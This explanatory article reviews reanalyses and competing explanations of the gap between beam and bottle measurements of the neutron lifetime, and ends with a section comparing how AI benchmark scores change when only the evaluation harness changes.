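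- Some neutrons were too fast to be held for good. Fomblin reliably reflects only neutrons with less energy than they would need to climb about a metre against gravity. A neutron slightly above this limit can get through if it hits the wall head-on, but it can survive for a long time on glancing hits.
- Liquid oil has tiny waves on its surface, and a neutron that bounces off them gains or loses a little energy. Physicists call this quasi-elastic scattering, and they discovered it on Fomblin only after MAMBO I had finished. A neutron that gains energy can end up above the limit.

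To measure the effects, Serebrov and Fomin simulated individual neutrons in the box. They set the true lifetime, applied the MAMBO I procedure to the simulated counts, and compared the result with the lifetime they had set. They could also switch each effect on or off. With both off, the procedure gave a lifetime 7.5 seconds too short at all waiting times. Gravity alone caused this error, which was close to the correction the MAMBO I team had calculated.

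When they added only the neutrons that were too fast, the answer was much higher for short waits but fell almost to the gravity-only value for long waits, because these neutrons gradually escaped. When they added only scattering, the answer rose with the waiting time, because the oil kept speeding neutrons up past the limit. When they added both effects, the answer fell at first and then levelled off several seconds above the gravity-only value.

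This levelling-off is a false plateau. The MAMBO I team knew about the neutrons that were too fast and expected longer waits to remove them. When the lifetime stopped changing with longer waits, they concluded that these neutrons were gone. But according to the simulation, scattering was replacing them as they escaped, so the remaining error had become nearly constant but not zero.

The numbers from an earlier version of the analysis, Serebrov and Fomin (2008), in *Monte Carlo simulation of the experiment MAMBO I*, show the plateau and a weakness of the simulation:

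| Waits compared (s) | Published lifetime (s) | Correction for both effects (s) | Corrected lifetime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112.5 and 225 | 891 ± 10 | −56.7 | 834.3 |
| 225 and 450 | 888.5 ± 4 | −14.6 | 873.9 |
| 450 and 900 | 889.2 ± 2.5 | −7.8 | 881.4 |
| 900 and 1,800 | 887.0 ± 1.5 | −5.3 | 881.7 |
| 1,800 and 3,600 | 887.1 ± 2.6 | −5.5 | 881.6 |

In the last two rows, doubling the waits changes the published lifetime by only 0.1 seconds, yet both values are more than 5 seconds too long if the simulation is right. The corrected values in the last three rows agree closely, but the corrected value in the first row is 834 seconds, which is far too low. For short waits, the correction depends heavily on how many neutrons near the limit entered the box, and nobody had measured that.

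In 2008 Serebrov and Fomin averaged all five rows and got a correction of −7.2 seconds. In 2010 they used only the three longest pairs of waits, for which the initial speeds matter much less, and got −6.0 ± 1.6 seconds. The new correction lowered the MAMBO I result from 887.6 to 881.6 seconds.

### Two cylinders and a ring of counters

The two-cylinder experiment was a cleverer design. The inner cylinder was 33 centimetres across and 90 long, and a gap of 2.5 centimetres separated it from the outer one. The team could store neutrons either in the inner cylinder or in the gap, where wall losses were about five times as high. Around the vessels they placed 24 counters to detect neutrons that had picked up heat from the walls and escaped. They could therefore measure the ratio of the two loss rates, ξ, instead of relying on the dimensions of the vessels. If τ₁ is the storage time in the inner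 cylinder and τ₂ the storage time in the gap, then

1/τ_n = (ξ/τ₁ − 1/τ₂)/(ξ − 1)

Setting ξ = 2 gives the calculation in the example above. The efficiency of the counters cancels out of ξ only if they detect the same share of escaping neutrons from both vessels. With storage times of 780 and 500 seconds, measuring ξ 1% too low makes the lifetime about 1.5 seconds too long. To justify a systematic uncertainty of 0.4 seconds, the team would have had to know ξ to within about 0.3%.

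Serebrov and Fomin found two reasons why ξ was too low. One was that the shutters the original team opened to empty the inner cylinder moved into the stored neutrons and sped some of them up, so these were lost before anyone could count them. When the team emptied the gap, the shutter moved away from the neutrons and mostly slowed them down. The team's graphs show a spike of heated neutrons when the inner cylinder is emptied but not when the gap is, though the team didn't discuss the spike in its papers. The simulation gave a correction of −2.8 ± 2 seconds.

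The other reason was that the counters surrounded the cylinders but did not cover the ends, so they caught only about half of the neutrons that escaped there. The inner cylinder had two end faces, while the gap had four and stuck out farther, so the counters missed a larger share of the neutrons escaping from the gap. This required a correction of −2.1 ± 1 seconds. The original team had noticed the effect but underestimated it, and their correction of +0.6 seconds had the wrong sign and also had to be removed.

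The corrections total −5.5 ± 2.4 seconds and lower the result from 885.4 to 879.9 seconds. Serebrov and Fomin also checked whether neutrons left in the inner cylinder could have contaminated the counts from the gap. They found no effect, but could not rule out one of about a second.

### Whether to believe the corrections

One objection is that Serebrov had an interest in the outcome. He and Fomin examined these experiments because the results disagreed with his, and every effect they found moved the results towards his. Even honest researchers may look hard for errors in a rival result until it agrees with theirs, then stop.

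Serebrov and Fomin also did not know the temperature of the oil in MAMBO I, so they assumed 10 °C. For the two-cylinder experiment, they assumed that the shutters moved 10 centimetres at 1 metre per second, and they guessed how much of each counter's length was sensitive. They acknowledge these gaps, and most of their 2.4-second uncertainty comes from gaps like these. In the 2008 version, they added that an official correction to MAMBO I was up to the MAMBO I team.

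In *Possible Systematic Effects in Fomblin Coated Storage Cell Neutron Lifetime Measurements* (2006), Steve Lamoreaux of Yale University had already reached the opposite conclusion about MAMBO I. He calculated that the surface waves change the neutrons' energies considerably but change the measured lifetime by less than 0.5 seconds. The scaled waits mostly cancel the effect, because neutrons hit the walls the same number of times in every box. He called the lack of published detail about the experiment "astounding" and could not model the experiment fully, so he compared simplified calculations with and without the waves.

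His calculation started with no neutrons above the limit and assumed that any neutron scattered over it was lost immediately. It therefore could not produce the false plateau, which depends on neutrons above the limit surviving for a while. Serebrov, Varlamov and colleagues (2007) argued similarly in their reply, *Comment to the article "Possible Systematic Effects in Fomblin Coated Storage Cell"*, that scattering does the most harm when some of the initial neutrons are already too fast.

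*Quasielastic scattering in the interaction of ultracold neutrons with a liquid wall* (2012), by Steyerl, Pendlebury and three colleagues, is the best reanalysis of MAMBO I. Two of the five had been on the original team. The group had no stake in Gravitrap, knew the apparatus better, and if anything had a reason to defend the old result. Colleagues in Grenoble found the original box and measured it again, which showed that the 1989 paper had misprinted the width of the ripples on the rear wall as 2 millimetres instead of 9 to 10. Ripples 2 millimetres wide would have made the wall's surface 2.3 times as large as a flat wall's, but the actual ripples added only about 20%.

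Steyerl and colleagues simulated neutrons that scattered over the limit and back. They criticised both earlier analyses for treating this as a one-way process and for simplifying the box. Their simulated storage times matched the measured ones to within 1%, but changed significantly when they prevented neutrons from returning. The simulation also confirmed that waiting does not clean the box completely. Even after two hours, some neutrons remained around the limit because scattering kept supplying new ones.

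All of these analyses start from the same raw lifetime of 878.8 seconds and differ only in how much they add to it:

| Analysis of MAMBO I | Added to the raw result (s) | Lifetime (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Original team, 1989 | 8.8 | 887.6 ± 3 |
| Lamoreaux | about 8.8 | no significant change |
| Serebrov and Fomin | 2.8 | 881.6 ± 3 |
| Steyerl and colleagues | 3.7 | 882.5 ± 2.1 |

The last two analyses differ by only 0.9 seconds, although they use different models and come from people with different interests. This is good evidence that the original correction was about 5 or 6 seconds too large. It is not conclusive, because both analyses rely on theories of how neutrons scatter from oil, and Steyerl and colleagues could not explain why Lamoreaux's answer was so different.

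The two-cylinder team also lowered its own result, from 885.4 to 881.6 seconds, in *Analysis and correction of the measurement of the neutron lifetime* (Arzumanov, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2012). This 3.8-second correction is smaller than the one Serebrov and Fomin had proposed, but well within their uncertainty. The team also raised its systematic uncertainty from 0.4 to 1.9 seconds, accepting that the original error bar had been much too small.

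MAMBO II, the successor to MAMBO I, tested the explanation more directly. It also had liquid Fomblin on its walls, but the experimenters removed the neutrons near and above the energy limit before storage began. The remaining neutrons had to gain more energy to escape, so scattering had much less influence. If the explanation was right, MAMBO II should have measured a shorter lifetime than MAMBO I, and it did. *Neutron lifetime measurement with the UCN trap-in-trap MAMBO II* (Pichlmaier, Varlamov and colleagues, 2010) reported 880.7 ± 1.8 seconds. This is only 2 sigma below the original MAMBO I result, but it is close to both corrected values and doesn't depend on a simulation of the older box.

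Laboratory measurements also confirmed that neutrons gain energy from the oil. Cherniavsky and colleagues put slow neutrons behind a 35-centimetre barrier, together with metal foils coated in Fomblin, and counted those that gained enough energy to get over it. At room temperature, this happened in about one in 100,000 collisions with the type of Fomblin that most lifetime experiments used. Cooling the oil until it stopped flowing reduced the rate to less than one in ten million. They cite an estimate that the effect can require a lifetime correction of up to 5 seconds at room temperature. They are not certain that surface waves cause the effect, which could also come from tiny droplets on the surface.

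Gravitrap's result may also have been wrong. Steyerl, Malik and colleagues (2010), in *Surface Roughness Effect on Ultracold Neutron Interaction With a Wall*, simulated its narrower vessel and found a possible leak. If the frozen oil was almost as smooth as a mirror, some fast neutrons could have bounced along the vessel's axis for a long time without reaching the opening. During the 2,000-second wait, a few would have shifted to steeper paths and escaped, raising the detector's background by about 15%, which Serebrov's team would probably not have noticed. Such a leak would make the measured lifetime too short. The team maintained that its data ruled out these long-lived paths, and the simulation left out the channel between the vessel and the detector. However, *New measurement of the neutron lifetime with a large gravitational trap* later reported 881.5 ± 0.9 seconds from a larger trap,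 which is 2.5 sigma above Gravitrap's result and close to the corrected results of the older bottles.

### Better agreement among bottles and a gap with the beams

The corrections largely resolved the disagreement between the bottle experiments. After the two-cylinder team's revision, the difference between its result and Gravitrap's shrank from 6.9 to 3.1 seconds, or from 5.5 to 1.4 sigma. Part of the drop in sigma comes from the revised result's larger uncertainty. With the old error bars, a difference of 3.1 seconds would still have been 2.5 sigma.

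But the corrections moved the bottle results further from the beam results. *New evaluation of neutron lifetime from UCN storage experiments and beam experiments* (Serebrov and Fomin, 2011) gives an average of 879.3 ± 0.6 seconds for the corrected bottle experiments and 889.1 ± 2.9 seconds for the beam experiments, a gap of 3.3 sigma. The original two-cylinder result had been only 1.2 sigma below the same beam average. If the corrected bottle results are right, the two methods agreed around 2000 partly because some bottle experiments had measured lifetimes several seconds too long.

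The reanalysis of the bottle experiments uncovered only errors specific to material bottles, and it did not explain why the beam experiments gave a longer lifetime. Serebrov and Fomin called the difference "an independent problem to be solved" and asked for more precise beam experiments.

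## Why the gap between beam and bottle remains unexplained

Serebrov and Fomin asked for more precise beam experiments, but these have been slow to arrive. The beam average still comes mostly from one experiment at NIST, with data collected more than twenty years ago. Other experiments that count protons in a beam also give long lifetimes, but with larger uncertainties. So one overlooked error at NIST could explain most of the gap, as Wietfeldt and colleagues, members of the NIST group, acknowledge.

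### Counting protons at NIST

The detector sees only a few decay protons per second. If it counted all the time, it would also record a lot of background, so the team stores the protons and counts them in short bursts. Nico, Dewey and colleagues, in *Measurement of the Neutron Lifetime by Counting Trapped Protons*, describe the cycle:

1. The neutron beam passes through a row of 16 gold-coated quartz rings inside a superconducting magnet. Three rings at the front form a "door" and three farther along form a "mirror", all at about +800 volts. Decay protons have at most 751 electronvolts of energy, which is too little to get past either end, and a magnetic field of 4.6 tesla keeps them from drifting sideways.
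2. After about 10 milliseconds, the team lowers the voltage on the door. The protons follow the magnetic field, which bends away from the beam, and most of them hit a silicon detector within about 10 microseconds.
3. The team flushes out any remaining charged particles and starts again.

The team has to know the length of the trap, but its ends are blurred. The voltage rises gradually near the door and the mirror, so the trap catches only some of the protons that appear there. To deal with this, the team moves the mirror and varies the number of rings in the middle section, n, from 3 to 10. Each ring and its spacer have a length l, and the two ends together act like an unknown extra length L_end. The ratio of proton counts to neutron counts is then

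R_p/R_n = (ε_p/(τ ε_n v)) × (nl + L_end)

where τ is the lifetime, ε_p and ε_n are the efficiencies of the two counters, and v is the reference speed. Plotting the ratio against n gives a straight line. L_end affects only the height of the line, so the team can calculate the lifetime from the slope without knowing L_end.

The efficiency of the proton counter is harder to correct for. Depending on the detector, between 0.2% and 2% of the protons bounce off its insensitive surface layer or deposit too little energy to register. The team repeated the measurement with different detectors and voltages, calculated how many protons should bounce back for each setup, and extrapolated to a detector from which none do. This resembles the extrapolation to a bottle without walls, and it covers a wide range, from measured lifetimes of 903 seconds down to 886. Wietfeldt and colleagues stand by their estimate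 that it adds an uncertainty of only 0.4 seconds, but they call such a large extrapolation "a systematic weakness of the experiment."

Serebrov, Chaikovskii and colleagues (2020), in *Search for explanation of the neutron lifetime anomaly*, objected to the straight line and simulated the losses for each detector instead. They got 888.2 seconds, about 2 seconds longer than the original result, so their correction would widen the gap. The NIST group rejects the correction because the simulation left out a layer of insensitive silicon.

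### The 2013 recalibration

The neutron count was the largest source of uncertainty in the original result. The lithium monitor registers only about three in every 100,000 neutrons that pass through it at the reference speed. The team calculated this share from the amount of lithium, the geometry of the detectors and a published value for how readily lithium-6 absorbs neutrons. Soon after publication, nuclear physicists lowered that value by 0.3%, which by itself would have raised the lifetime by 2.4 seconds.

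Yue and colleagues removed this dependence. They sent neutrons of a single wavelength through the same monitor and then into a block of boron carbide thick enough to absorb them all. Absorbed neutrons produce gamma rays, which the team counted with detectors calibrated in several steps against a plutonium source of known activity. According to *Precision determination of absolute neutron flux* (2018), the method ultimately depends only on "simple geometry and chronometry."

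The team found that the monitor was 0.16% less efficient than it had calculated, and correcting for this added 1.4 seconds to the lifetime. The total uncertainty fell from 3.4 to 2.3 seconds, and the gap between beam and bottle grew from 2.6 to 3.8 sigma. Because the recalibration took place years after the original experiment, the team also had to check that the monitor had not changed. It compared several lithium layers with measurements from 1995 and found no sign that any lithium had come off, but added 0.9 seconds of uncertainty in case some had.

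This makes an error in the neutron count a less likely explanation, but Yue and colleagues did not recheck the proton count. Losing about 1% of the protons would explain the gap, so physicists have looked for such a loss ever since.

### A bottle without walls

The magnetic-bottle average depends mostly on the UCNτ experiment. *Improved neutron lifetime measurement with UCNτ* (Gonzalez, Fries and colleagues, 2021) reports a lifetime of 877.75 seconds, based on a count of about 38 million surviving neutrons. The statistical uncertainty is 0.28 seconds and the systematic uncertainty is about 0.2 seconds.

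A neutron behaves like a tiny magnet, so a strong magnetic field repels or attracts it depending on the direction of its spin. The team lines up the spins so that the magnets in the bowl repel the neutrons. Neutrons can still be lost if their spin flips, if they start with enough energy to climb over the rim, or if vibrations give them that energy later. A weak additional field prevents spin flips. The team removes the energetic neutrons by lowering absorbing surfaces into the top of the trap for 50 seconds before the wait begins.

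After the wait, the team lowered the detector in three stages. In the first, it reached only the height of the absorbing surfaces, where it should detect neutrons only if some have too much energy, and it detected none. In the test runs without cleaning, it did detect neutrons at this height, and the measured lifetime was about 15 seconds shorter. The team concluded that each of the three kinds of loss adds an uncertainty of only about 0.1 seconds.

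In 2017 an aluminium part the size of a matchbox fell into the trap, where it remained while about a third of the data were collected. Neutrons that hit it could disappear. To estimate this loss, the team later wrapped the part in polyethylene, which removes almost every neutron that touches it, and put it back in the same place. They used the extra losses to calculate how often neutrons hit the part, and corrected the affected data by only about 0.15 seconds. The result has barely changed with three more years of data. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New measurement of free neutron lifetime achieves world-record precision* (2025) gives 877.83 seconds, with an uncertainty of less than 0.3 seconds.

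Bottle experiments include both magnetic traps and material bottles, and Wietfeldt's average lifetime for the traps is 2.3 seconds, or 4.0 sigma, below the average for material bottles. Unnoticed losses in the traps could explain this difference, but in UCNτ they would have to be about nine times the team's combined allowance for the three kinds of loss above. Alternatively, the material-bottle teams may still be overcorrecting for wall losses, as some older experiments did. Neither error would be large enough to close the gap between bottles and beams.

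### Protons lost to leftover gas

Even a very good vacuum contains some gas. Serebrov (2019) argued in *Neutron lifetime beam anomaly and possible explanation* that this gas probably caused the discrepancy through charge exchange. A trapped proton can take an electron from a gas molecule and become a neutral hydrogen atom. The atom escapes because the trap cannot hold neutral particles, while the molecule stays behind as a slow, positively charged ion. If the detector misses this ion, the team counts one decay too few.

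The chance that this happens to a proton is roughly nσx. Here n is the number of gas molecules per unit volume, σ is the cross-section, which measures how readily a proton and a gas molecule exchange an electron, and x is the distance the proton travels. This distance is long because the fastest protons cover almost 4 kilometres in 10 milliseconds as they bounce back and forth.

Nobody measured the gas inside the NIST trap. A gauge in a warmer part of the apparatus showed about 10⁻⁹ millibars, a trillionth of atmospheric pressure. Serebrov and colleagues used this reading to estimate the gas density in the colder trap, assuming a typical mixture of leftover gases. If they are right, the measured lifetime is about 11 seconds too long, enough to explain the whole gap.

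But the NIST data contradict this version. Heavy ions get through a thin gold layer on the detector much more easily than through a thick one or through silicon dioxide. The error should therefore have been about 7 seconds with the thinnest gold and 15 seconds with silicon dioxide, but the measurements show no such difference. Serebrov and colleagues noticed this themselves and concluded that most of the heavier gases had probably frozen onto cold surfaces.

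With only hydrogen left, their correction falls to 3.4 seconds. Most of it comes from assuming that slow hydrogen ions often reach the detector too late to count as protons. Closing the gap this way would require a pressure 2.6 times the gauge reading. They still considered charge exchange with hydrogen the most probable explanation.

The NIST group had already replied to an earlier version in *A Comment on "The possible explanation of neutron lifetime beam anomaly"* (2020), and Wietfeldt and colleagues later gave a fuller answer. The trap sits inside a steel tube at 8 degrees above absolute zero, so most gas molecules freeze onto the tube after a few collisions, and only hydrogen and helium should remain in significant amounts. The gauge reading was an upper limit, because the true pressure was below the gauge's range. With the correct geometry, hydrogen ions arrive in time for the detector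 to count them.

Caylor and colleagues tested the hydrogen explanation on a newer version of the apparatus. They installed two thin silicon windows that let the neutron beam through but can close off the cold tube from the warmer parts of the vacuum system. With the windows open, the pressure near the proton detector was about three times as high, and more particles arrived at the time expected for hydrogen ions. Late arrivals also increased when the team held the protons longer. Charge exchange should produce both results.

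Charge exchange does happen, but it hardly affects the count, because the detector registers most hydrogen ions about as well as protons. Up to 5% of the particles in these tests were hydrogen ions, which with one of the detectors would change the lifetime by only about 0.5 seconds. Caylor and colleagues then searched the original NIST data for late arrivals and found none, although they could have missed a share below about 1%. Correcting for an undetected share of that size would shorten the lifetime by at most 0.3 seconds.

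This is strong evidence against a large error from hydrogen, but the test did not directly cover other gases, which Caylor and colleagues assume the cold tube removed. Wietfeldt and colleagues mention that gas could still leak out of the trap's own parts, or molecules could fly in from the warm section without touching the tube. If heavier molecules such as nitrogen or methane became trapped as ions, they would be hard to detect. Silagadze writes that the NIST group refuted the concerns about its experiment, but the group itself does not claim that much.

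### Counting electrons at J-PARC

Another experiment with the NIST trap could lose protons in the same unknown way and give 888 seconds again. A method with different sources of error is more informative because it would be wrong by the same amount only by coincidence.

Fuwa and colleagues built such an experiment at J-PARC, an accelerator centre in Japan. They cut the neutron beam into bunches 40 centimetres long and send each bunch through a metre-long chamber of helium and carbon dioxide. Wires in the chamber record the tracks of charged particles, which include the electrons from neutron decay. The team also adds a small, known amount of helium-3, which absorbs some of the neutrons and produces charged particles as well. Both reactions take place in the same gas, so the lifetime follows from the ratio of the two counts:

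τ = (1/(ρσv)) × (S_He/ε_He)/(S_β/ε_β)

Here S_He and S_β are the numbers of helium-3 reactions and neutron decays, ε_He and ε_β are the efficiencies for detecting them, ρ is the density of helium-3, and σ is its cross-section for absorbing a neutron at the reference speed v. The experiment doesn't store protons or bounce neutrons off walls, so it avoids the main suspected errors of both older methods.

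The J-PARC result of 877.2 seconds has a statistical uncertainty of 1.7 seconds and a systematic uncertainty of +4.0/−3.6 seconds. It is 10.8 seconds below the proton-counting average, but because of the large uncertainty this difference is only 2.3 sigma. Including it lowers the beam average to 886.0 ± 1.8 seconds, which is still 4.0 sigma from the bottle results. But the combined average hides the fact that counting electrons and counting protons gave quite different lifetimes.

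The J-PARC measurements also disagree with one another. The team used two gas pressures and two versions of the device that cuts the beam into bunches, and the four combinations gave lifetimes from 870.9 to 884.8 seconds. A consistency test gives a chi-squared of 15.8 for 3 degrees of freedom. If the uncertainties were right, chance would produce a value that large only about once in 800 tries. The 884.8-second result came from the combination with the smallest systematic uncertainties, so the close match between the overall result and the bottle results may be partly luck.

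Fuwa and colleagues do not know why the four results differ, but they do report a background problem. Some neutrons scatter off the gas, hit the surrounding material and produce gamma rays, which can look like decays. At the higher pressure, this background was about 5% of the decay signal, four times what their simulation had predicted. They suspect that neutrons escape through gaps in the shielding. They adjusted the simulation to match the data, but if the background estimate were wrong by a fifth, the lifetime would shift by about 9 seconds.

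### Whether both results could be right

Neither the bottle nor the beam experiments would need to be wrong if about 1.2% of neutrons disappeared without leaving a proton to count.

One such decay certainly occurs. Occasionally the proton and electron stay together as a hydrogen atom, which has no charge and escapes the trap. But theory predicts this in only about four decays per million, and it would have to happen about 3,000 times as often to explain the gap. Silagadze describes a proposal that would increase the rate enough, but it relies on a solution of the electron's equations that physicists normally reject because it grows without limit close to the proton. According to Silagadze, including this solution in the theory would also change hydrogen's energy levels, which physicists have measured very precisely.

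A more popular idea is that some neutrons decay into dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. *Bayesian exploration of weakly interacting models of dark matter admixed neutron stars* (2026) examines a version in which the neutron turns into two dark particles. Their combined mass must be below the neutron's mass of 939.565 MeV for the decay to happen, and above 937.993 MeV, or certain stable nuclei would fall apart. The range between these limits is only 0.17% of the neutron's mass.

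Neutron stars are a further problem for this idea. If their neutrons could turn into dark particles, the matter inside them would resist gravity less well, which would make the heaviest observed neutron stars hard to explain. Theorists can avoid this by adding a force that makes dark particles repel one another, but this adds another untested assumption. Gonzalez and colleagues note that direct searches for particular dark decays have also narrowed the possibilities.

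The J-PARC experiment also tests dark decay. It counts electrons, so like the NIST experiment it would miss any neutron that decayed into dark matter. If dark decay explains the gap, J-PARC should measure a lifetime of about 888 seconds. It measured 877.2 seconds, which suggests an error specific to the NIST method instead. But the difference is only 2.3 sigma, and J-PARC's own measurements disagree with each other, so the result can't rule out dark decay.

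The mirror-neutron proposal assumes that ordinary matter has a hidden copy. In one version, a neutron and its mirror partner differ in energy by about 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. A magnetic field of a few tesla can cancel this difference, so about 1% of the neutrons in a beam experiment's strong magnet would turn into mirror neutrons and decay unseen. J-PARC has no such magnet around its gas chamber, so it could still measure the same lifetime as the bottles.

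Silagadze reports that later experiments have severely restricted this version. *No show again for mirror neutrons* (Dumé, 2026) reports that a search at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland also found no mirror neutrons. However, null results don't all apply to the same proposal. *Laboratory constraints on peV-scale mass splitting between ordinary and sterile neutron states* (Ayres, 2026) sets limits for energy differences around 10⁻¹² electronvolts, about 100,000 times smaller than the energy difference that would explain the gap between the lifetimes.

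A third proposal is that some neutrons may start out in an excited state that decays at a different rate. Beam experiments observe neutrons 2 to 25 milliseconds after they leave the reactor, while bottle experiments usually start more than 300 seconds later, when the neutrons would have left that state. Experiments have found no support for this, but they have not tested every possible version. For the remaining versions, Silagadze calculated that the extra state would have increased the number of neutrons in the early universe and produced far more helium than astronomers observe, which rules out the standard form of the proposal.

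CERN Courier's report on a workshop at PSI in September 2025 says that studies had largely excluded exotic explanations.

### Checks from helium and from theory

Helium also provides an estimate of the lifetime itself. In the first minutes after the Big Bang, most neutrons that had not yet decayed ended up in helium nuclei, so a longer neutron lifetime would mean more helium in the universe. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) uses the observed amount to estimate a lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds. This agrees with the bottle experiments and with J-PARC, and is 2.4 sigma below the proton-counting experiments.

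Neither detectors nor traps can affect this estimate, but it is uncertain because it assumes the standard account of the early universe and because astronomers have to infer the original amount of helium from gas that stars have since altered. When Nico and colleagues published their result, the observed amount of helium was lower than theory predicted, and physicists mostly blamed errors in the astronomy.

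The other check uses the theory of neutron decay. The rate depends on two numbers that physicists can measure without timing any neutrons. One is the axial coupling, g_A, which describes how strongly the neutron's spin takes part in the decay. The other, V_ud, describes how readily one type of quark turns into another. Czarnecki, Marciano and Sirlin (2018), in *Neutron Lifetime and Axial Coupling Connection*, relate them to the lifetime:

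|V_ud|² τ (1 + 3g_A²) = 4,908.6 ± 1.9 seconds

With |V_ud| = 0.97419, the magnetic-bottle lifetime of 877.8 seconds requires g_A = 1.277, while the beam average of 888.1 seconds requires g_A = 1.268. *On Continuum-State and Bound-State Beta Decay Rates of the Neutron* (2009) uses a measured g_A of 1.2750 ± 0.0009 to calculate a lifetime of 880.4 ± 1.1 seconds, which is 3.4 sigma below the beam average and 2.3 sigma above the magnetic-bottle value.

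This check also counts against dark decay, because the formula gives only the rate of ordinary decay. If an invisible decay explained the gap, the ordinary decay rate would correspond to a lifetime of 888 seconds, and g_A should be close to 1.268. The measured value instead suggests that the NIST experiment missed some ordinary decays.

The value of g_A is also somewhat disputed. Physicists can obtain it from the direction in which electrons leave neutrons with aligned spins, as the 2009 calculation did, or from the angle between the electron and the antineutrino. Wietfeldt puts the disagreement between these two methods at 2.3 sigma. Physicists in 2002 also did not treat g_A as a clear prediction of a shorter lifetime. Czarnecki, Marciano and Sirlin see the large value measured that year as a "harbinger" of the later bottle results. *Comment on "Neutron Lifetime and Axial Coupling Constant"*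 (2018), by a physicist who worked on the 2002 measurement, replies that the situation was much less clear at the time, and notes that the Particle Data Group left the short bottle result out of its average until 2010.

### Blinding and the next experiments

Physicists now know the two likely results of a new experiment, so teams use blinding, which hides the true result from them until they have settled the analysis.

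For UCNτ, Gonzalez and colleagues shifted their measured lifetime by an unknown amount of up to 15 seconds in either direction, and removed the shift only after three separate analyses agreed to within 0.1 seconds. At J-PARC, Fuwa and colleagues randomly changed the density of helium-3 in their calculations by up to 10%, which could change the calculated lifetime by almost 90 seconds, and restored the true value after settling on an analysis method.

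Blinding can't correct an error in the apparatus. The J-PARC analysis was blind, and its four sets of measurements still disagreed. Wietfeldt therefore combines blinding with two other rules for future experiments:

1. Spend about as much time collecting data for checks on systematic errors as for the measurement itself.
2. Publish a careful and complete list of systematic errors and their sizes.
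3. Use a blinding factor that covers the whole discrepancy, which is 10 seconds for the neutron lifetime.

The third rule matters because if the blinding could shift a result by only 2 seconds, the team would still know whether it was near 878 or 888 seconds. The NIST group has followed the first rule with its newer apparatus. Caylor and colleagues used data from 2018 to 2020 to study systematic errors, and the group has not reported a lifetime from those data.

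Several teams are working on new measurements. UCNτ's successor should hold 5 to 10 times as many neutrons per unit volume, with a target uncertainty of 0.1 seconds. A second magnetic trap, τSPECT at PSI, has started taking data. *Ultra-cold neutron simulation framework for the free neutron lifetime experiment τSPECT* (2025) describes this trap as fully magnetic, whereas UCNτ relies on gravity to close the top. If τSPECT also measures about 878 seconds, an error specific to UCNτ will be less likely. The J-PARC team plans to put its gas chamber in a magnetic field, which should reduce the gamma-ray background by a factor of 50.

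*A perfect crystal neutron loop cavity* (2026) proposes an unusual kind of bottle, in which neutrons circulate inside a silicon crystal with about 100,000 times the energy of ultracold neutrons. The experiment would count surviving neutrons, as other bottle experiments do, but at energies typical of a beam. J-PARC's result was still the latest from a beam experiment when Silagadze reviewed the puzzle in November 2026.

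NIST's next experiments should be the most direct test of its proton count. *Determination of the Free Neutron Lifetime* (2014) described plans for a second, independent way to count the neutrons and a final uncertainty well below one second. The last of these experiments will also have a larger proton detector, which gives protons that bounce off another chance to register and so makes the extrapolation from 903 to 886 seconds much shorter. The group also wants to hold protons for anywhere between 1 and 100 milliseconds. The original trap became unstable after about 10 milliseconds, but closing the silicon windows keeps the new one stable more than ten times as long. If gas or anything else gradually removes protons, the measured lifetime will rise with the holding time, so the group can detect the loss without knowing which gas is responsible.

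## How far scores move when only the harness changes

The beam and bottle methods give neutron lifetimes that differ by about 1%. When evaluators run one AI model in two harnesses, the scores they report differ by anywhere from 0 to 74 percentage points. Part of this range comes from how evaluators compare harnesses. In a controlled study, one team runs the same model on the same tasks and changes only the harness. A leaderboard collects results from many teams, often with different budgets and settings, so two entries for the same model may differ for reasons other than the harness.

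### From simple questions to agent tasks

On a question set, the harness does little more than build a prompt and read the answer. With different prompts and temperatures, gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so a score near 77% has a standard error of 3 points, and the spread is not good evidence that the prompt mattered. Epoch AI considers a range like this typical of modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks, though prompts used to matter more.

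In agent tasks, the harness also supplies the tools and controls what the model sees at each step. Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changes the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15 points, or about 75 problems, and the score of GPT-5 by up to 11 points.

Scores for some older models varied even more. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in Epoch AI's harness, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a harness called Agentless. They also found that some models often failed tasks only because they could not call the tools in Epoch AI's harness.

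### Leaderboard comparisons

Many of the widest gaps between harnesses come from public leaderboards. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is one of the few that name both the harness and the model for every result, including those on *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. In their position paper on disclosing harnesses, Zhang and colleagues cite three gaps from HAL, the widest being nearly 48 points for OpenAI's o4-mini. For SWE-bench Pro, they cite a leaderboard by Morph, which makes a search tool for coding agents.

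*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* gives results for two models, each in two harnesses, on questions about large codebases. In the table, Claude Code and Codex are the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, and mini-SWE-agent is a minimal open-source harness.

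| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34 (HAL Generalist) | 68 (SWE-agent) | 34 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5, medium effort | 12 (HAL Generalist) | 46 (SWE-agent) | 34 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9 (SEAL) | 55.4 (Claude Code) | 9.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0 (Claude Code) | 79.8 (ForgeCode) | 21.8 |
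| SWE Atlas | GPT-5.4 | 36.3 (mini-SWE-agent) | 40.8 (Codex) | 4.5 |
| SWE Atlas | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 (mini-SWE-agent) | 33.3 (Claude Code) | 3.3 |

Chance can't explain the HAL gaps. Even if we treat the two scores as independent samples of 50 tasks, the difference between 68% and 34% is 3.6 sigma. But the lower scores come from a general-purpose agent that has to work on many benchmarks, and the higher ones from a harness designed for repairing software. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared several harnesses with HAL's, and they warn that many of their results depend on this baseline. They note that many of the same harnesses would look amazing compared with one that allowed no tool calls.

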